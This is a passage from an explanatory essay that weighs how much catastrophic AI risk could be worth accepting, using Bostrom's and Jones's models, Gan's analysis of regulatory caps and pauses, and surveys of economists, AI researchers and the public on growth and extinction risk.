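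Another reader pointed out that Bostrom's simplest model treats a 97 percent chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 97 percent of people, provided the survivors live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the second monstrous, and the first is arguably worse because it might leave nobody to rebuild. Bostrom replied that the model shows only that life expectancy rises at any risk below 97 percent, not that a risk that high is "acceptable", and that it ignores fairness and the falling value of extra years. The misunderstanding is easy to explain, since his paper lists these thresholds under the heading "Acceptable AI-risk".

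Fairness also depends on who gets the treatments. Old, ill and poor people have less to lose from a gamble, and many of them have less time to wait. Bostrom concludes that they should generally prefer an earlier launch, and that giving extra weight to the worst off shortens the best delay. His argument assumes that they would share in the benefits. Suppose only a tenth of people get the treatment and live for 1,400 more years, while everyone else still has 40. The average is 176 years, so a launch with a risk of up to 77 percent would raise average life expectancy, even though nine in ten people would bear that risk and gain nothing.

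Some failures could be worse than death. A tyrant with obedient AI might keep people alive in misery, and the break-even formula then needs a negative value for failure. If life after a failure were as bad as an average American's life now is good, the break-even risk for infinite income with γ = 2 would fall from 14 to 8 percent. Bostrom's threshold would fall only from 97 to 94 percent if a failure meant 40 such years, because the 1,400 good years that success brings in his model far outweigh them.

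### Paying for safety without knowing how well it works

More spending on safety research can also reduce the risk. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from US policymakers' valuation of a life at about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. If the danger lies within the next two decades, this could justify spending 5 percent of GDP a year. For comparison, Jones estimates that Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP during the Covid pandemic in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent.

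The $100,000 is the value of removing the whole 1 percent risk, so the right amount to spend depends on how much of the risk research can remove. Spending 1 percent of GDP a year for twenty years would cost about $17,000 per person, so it would have to reduce the risk by at least 0.17 percentage points to be worthwhile. Jones ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions about the danger, its timing and the effectiveness of spending. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, reports that the best level of spending was slightly more than 8 percent of GDP. In about a third of the simulations, the best level was zero because the risk was negligible or the spending did no good. Jones concludes that the United States should spend at least 1 percent of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. Most of his scenarios justify that much even if future generations don't count.

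Regulators also have to make promises without knowing how productive safety research will be. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan shows how a monthly cap on risk can conflict with a one-year limit on delay. Without any safety research, the final model in his example would pose about 57 times the risk the cap allows, so researchers would have to halve that risk almost six times. If the company developing the model used all its computing power for safety, each halving would take about three months on Gan's main assumptions, and the full reduction would take 17 months. The company has 30 months, including the permitted year of delay. If research is half as productive as Gan assumes, the company needs 34 months, and the regulator has to give up either the cap or the deadline.

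Slowing development can raise the chance of catastrophe if safety research achieves nothing, because companies then operate each dangerous model for longer. In Gan's example, rules that leave only about 8 percent of computing power for developing better models would in that case raise the chance by 5.4 percentage points.

Gan also tests whether a one-year pause should come early or late. If what researchers learn about safety on early models still applies to later ones, an immediate pause is best, and it cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent. If safety research instead triples in productivity as models improve, but half of what researchers learn on early models becomes useless, the best pause starts about nine months into development, as Bostrom's advice would suggest. That pause leaves a 27 percent chance of catastrophe, only slightly below the 30 percent for an immediate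 pause. In the cases Gan compares, a regulator who doesn't know how safety research will develop would lose little by pausing early.

A monthly cap also limits total risk less than it seems to. Gan's cap of about 5 percent a month would by itself allow a 77 percent chance of catastrophe over 30 months. The actual risk under his plans is much lower, because the monthly risk is near the cap only towards the end. But even a plan that keeps both promises can leave a total risk of 8 percent. By Jones's figures for γ = 2, that is slightly more than even infinite income could justify, but far less than the 29 percent that rapid growth and halved mortality could justify together. A regulator could therefore defend such a plan only if it expected AI to make people live longer as well as richer, and could show that more time would not make AI much safer.

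## What experts and the public expect

How much risk is worth taking depends on the size of AI's gains, which nobody has observed yet. Researchers have therefore asked economists, AI specialists and the public what they expect. The answers cover growth, jobs and the chance of disaster, but rarely the net effect of well-regulated AI.

### Growth forecasts

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed five groups between October 2025 and February 2026: 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 "superforecasters" with an outstanding record of predicting events, and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average.

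It described three levels that AI might reach by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory. On average, economists gave these scenarios probabilities of 39, 47 and 14 percent. Yet the median member of every group expected the US economy to grow by only about 2.5 percent a year up to 2030, slightly more than the 2 percent in typical official and private forecasts.

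The table gives the median economist's forecasts for 2050.

| | Recent figure | 2050, overall forecast | 2050, if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Workers' share of output | 55.5% | 50% | 45% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth | 71.2% | 75% | 80% |
| Median household income, after inflation | $80,610 | $93,175 | $100,000 |
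| Life satisfaction, from 0 to 10 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 6.5 |

If AI progresses rapidly and outperforms people at most tasks by 2030, economists expect the economy of 2050 to be about 25 percent larger than in the overall forecast, but the median American household's income to be only 7 percent higher. With log utility, that extra income would raise the household's welfare by only about 1 percent. Economists also expect life satisfaction to be 0.2 points lower, a difference too small to rely on, while superforecasters expect a score of 7.0 in every scenario.

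If progress is rapid, the other groups expect faster growth in 2050, with superforecasters at 4 percent a year, the public at 4.5 percent and the AI specialists at 5.3 percent. These forecasts are still far below the 15 percent in Anthropic's extreme scenario, even though that scenario doesn't account for rapid advances in robotics. To explain their forecasts, economists wrote that new technologies take decades to spread, that the population is ageing, and that energy and chips are scarce. Slow adoption is a good reason to expect modest growth in 2030 but a much weaker one for 2050. Karger and his co-authors suggest that the forecasts may also be cautious because the survey prominently displayed past growth rates next to the questions.

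The sample may also be unrepresentative, since only 147 of the 4,866 experts invited, or 3 percent, finished. Weighting the economists' answers to match the experience and location of everyone invited made little difference, but it can't correct for differences in opinion between those who finished and those who didn't.

### What experts disagree about

Tom Cunningham has argued that people who disagree about AI's economic effects mostly disagree about how capable AI will become. Karger and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion. They asked economists for a range as well as a best guess for growth in 2030, which let them separate the sources of variation in the forecasts. About 84 percent of the variation comes from each economist's own uncertainty, 16 percent from disagreement about how fast the economy would grow at a given level of AI progress, and only 0.3 percent from disagreement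 about how likely rapid progress is.

The last figure is so small because most economists expect rapid progress to add only about one percentage point to growth. An economist who puts the chance of rapid progress at 20 percent rather than 7 percent should therefore forecast growth only about 0.1 points higher. Even when economists all assume rapid progress, their forecasts differ, with the middle half running from 2.9 to 4.5 percent.

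The main weakness of this result is that "rapid progress" covers a wide range. One economist may imagine AI slightly better than people and another AI far beyond them, and the calculation would count their disagreement as one about economics. Karger and his co-authors think this happened only to a limited extent, because respondents described broadly similar AI in their written explanations. The finding is convincing for economists but less so for the dispute between economists and the AI insiders who predict 30 percent growth, since few people with such views took part. If the finding is right, even impressive new models will do little to change sceptical economists' minds until growth speeds up.

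The 14 percent probability of rapid progress is also rough, because the survey asked people which scenario a panel of experts would choose as the best match. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post by the forum writer titotal, criticises a similar question in another survey for asking people to predict a panel's verdict instead of the state of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute, which worked on both surveys, revised its report on that other survey in response. A commenter on the post adds that even the slow scenario is very ambitious, which may push people's estimates upwards.

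But experts have sometimes underestimated AI progress. In the survey reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best AI would score 14 percent on a hard programming test in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent on one set of the test's problems.

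### AI researchers on good and bad outcomes

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked the researchers to suppose that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Each researcher then divided 100 percent probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity: "extremely good" (such as fast-growing human flourishing), mildly good, neutral, mildly bad and "extremely bad" (such as human extinction).

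Sixty-eight percent of researchers thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but 48 percent of these optimists still gave at least a 5 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome. The median researcher gave a 10 percent chance of an extremely good outcome and a 5 percent chance of an extremely bad one.

Those answers are now three years old. AI Impacts, the group that runs the survey, held another round in 2024, and Grace (2025) said in *FAQ* that the results were coming soon. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a different survey, whose respondents it loosely calls junior AI professionals. Three-quarters of them put the probability of extremely bad outcomes above 10 percent, compared with at most 38 percent of the researchers in 2023. The gap is probably due more to who answered than to any change in the danger.

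Someone can think good outcomes are more likely than bad ones and still expect a net loss. Extinction would be a loss of 100 percent of welfare, while unlimited income would add at most 17 percent with γ = 2. If those are what "extremely bad" and "extremely good" mean, the median answers imply that the two extremes together contribute −3.3 percent to expected welfare. The remaining outcomes would need to bring an average gain of about 4 percent for AI to break even. If "extremely good" instead means lives twice as long, the extremes contribute +5 percent. The survey doesn't show which of these the researchers had in mind, and its example of an extremely good outcome, rapid growth in flourishing, is much less extreme than extinction.

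Headlines about a 5 percent chance of extinction prompted a critical article in Scientific American, *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Critics often object that only 15 percent of those invited took part, and that researchers who don't worry about AI may have ignored the invitation. Grace and colleagues reply that the invitation gave few clues about the content, that they paid participants, and that they looked for signs of such bias and found nothing large. Only a tenth of respondents had thought extensively about the social effects of AI smarter than people, which is a good answer to the suspicion that mainly committed worriers replied.

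The effect of wording is a more serious problem. Researchers asked for the year by which machines would have a 50 percent chance of outperforming people at every task put it 17 years away. Those asked instead for probabilities at fixed years gave answers that implied 34 years. The combined forecast was 2047 when the question was about every task and 2116 when it was about every occupation. Questions about risk may be just as sensitive to wording. Grace and her co-authors cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI differed by a factor of almost a million, depending on whether the question included examples of other unlikely events.

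The median answers to three questions that asked more directly about extinction or permanent disempowerment were 5 or 10 percent, so the concern doesn't come from one badly worded question. But the figures are much better evidence that many AI researchers take the danger seriously than that its probability is 5 percent. In a 2022 study, superforecasters put the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, and AI experts put it at 3 percent.

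Despite their concern about disaster, AI researchers didn't clearly favor slowing down. When Grace and her colleagues asked which rate of progress would make researchers most optimistic, 35 percent chose slower and 39 percent chose faster. Seventy percent wanted society to give safety research a higher priority.

### Good or bad overall

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a closer measure of the expected net effect. In April and May 2026, 58 percent of experts and 70 percent of superforecasters expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 42 percent of the public.

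The same survey asked how important AI would be by 2040. On average, experts gave a 35 percent chance that it would matter about as much as electricity, 24 percent as much as agriculture, and 11 percent as much as the rise of humans. These add up to 70 percent, so experts seem more confident that AI will be enormously important than that it will be good. About two-thirds of both experts and the public expect AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships.

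That last answer would worry wellbeing researchers, several of whom consider relationships far more important than convenience. Twenty-six members of the World Wellbeing Panel responded to two statements in February 2025 for *Artificial intelligence and wellbeing* (Barrington-Leigh, Beatton and colleagues, 2025).

| Statement | Agree | Neither | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advances in AI since 2000 have improved human wellbeing overall | 4 | 17 | 5 |
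| Strong government regulation is critical to good effects on wellbeing in future | 14 | 8 | 4 |

Those who thought AI had helped mentioned productivity and medical diagnosis. Those who disagreed blamed surveillance, propaganda and social media algorithms that hold people's attention with divisive or addictive material. Many in the middle said there was too little evidence. Because the statement covers the years since 2000, much of this is a judgment of social media, and it is weak evidence about machines that could cure diseases or do most work.

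Supporters of regulation argued that AI companies know far more about their users than users know about the products, so people's choices may not serve their own wellbeing. They also argued that the largest networks tend to beat smaller ones, which concentrates power in a few companies. Opponents mostly doubted that governments could keep up with AI or enforce the rules. One preferred narrow rules against documented harms, arguing that strong rules can slow innovation and keep out small firms.

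All four panel members who thought AI had improved wellbeing agreed that strong regulation is critical, as did three of the five who thought it hadn't. In this small group, wanting regulation was not a sign of pessimism about AI.

### The American public

In August 2026, Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 US adults for Anthropic's scenario paper. About a quarter thought AI could already build and maintain a software product as well as a professional. 39 percent expected AI to make a Nobel-level scientific discovery by 2030, while 40 percent thought it never would.

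The survey asked what AI will be able to do, how widely people will use it, how much time it will save, how often it will work alone, and how long displaced workers will need to find a job in a new occupation. It didn't ask about GDP, so the researchers estimated the effect with their economic model, using answers from the 3,259 people who completed every question. The median result was GDP 8.6 percent higher in 2030 than without AI, close to the paper's "substantial" scenario. For the middle half of respondents, the gain ranged from 3 to 19 percent.

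That implies growth of about 3.7 percent a year from 2025 to 2029. When Karger's team asked members of the public directly about growth in those years, the median answer was 2.4 percent. The samples and dates differ, but much of the gap probably comes from the method. People asked about growth can start from the usual rate, while people asked about AI's abilities never have to consider whether the growth their answers imply is plausible. The 3.7 percent figure also depends on the model's own assumptions, such as plenty of capital for new machines, so it isn't simply public opinion.

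Between 2022 and 2025, the share of people who think AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks rose in many of the 30 countries that Ipsos polled, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

The American public wants more policy action than economists do. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, 57 percent of the public but 14 percent of economists supported a guaranteed government job for anyone who wants one. Retraining for displaced workers was popular with every group. None of the survey's six policies was a safety rule, so the answers mostly concern how to share the gains and look after workers.

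### Doubts about AI and doubts about government

Most of these surveys measure what people expect to happen, which depends partly on how well they expect governments to regulate AI. Suppose one person expects AI to bring a gain of 50 under good rules and a loss of 50 under bad ones, and considers them equally likely. Another expects AI to make no difference under any rules. Both should answer that the overall effect will be neutral, although the first is convinced that well-regulated AI would be very good for the world. Similarly, one member of the wellbeing panel completely agreed that strong regulation is critical but doubted that it would manage to steer AI.

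A better survey would have respondents estimate the chance of good regulation and the net effect of advanced AI with and without it. Karger's team did something similar by asking for separate forecasts under each scenario for AI progress.

The distinction could change whether the risk is worth taking. A researcher who gives a 5 percent chance of extinction might think good and bad regulation equally likely, with a risk of 1 percent under good rules and 9 percent under bad ones. In Jones's model with γ = 2, growth of 10 percent a year justifies a risk of up to 4.9 percent. If that growth were the only benefit, this researcher should narrowly reject advanced AI as things stand, but accept it if she could count on good rules.
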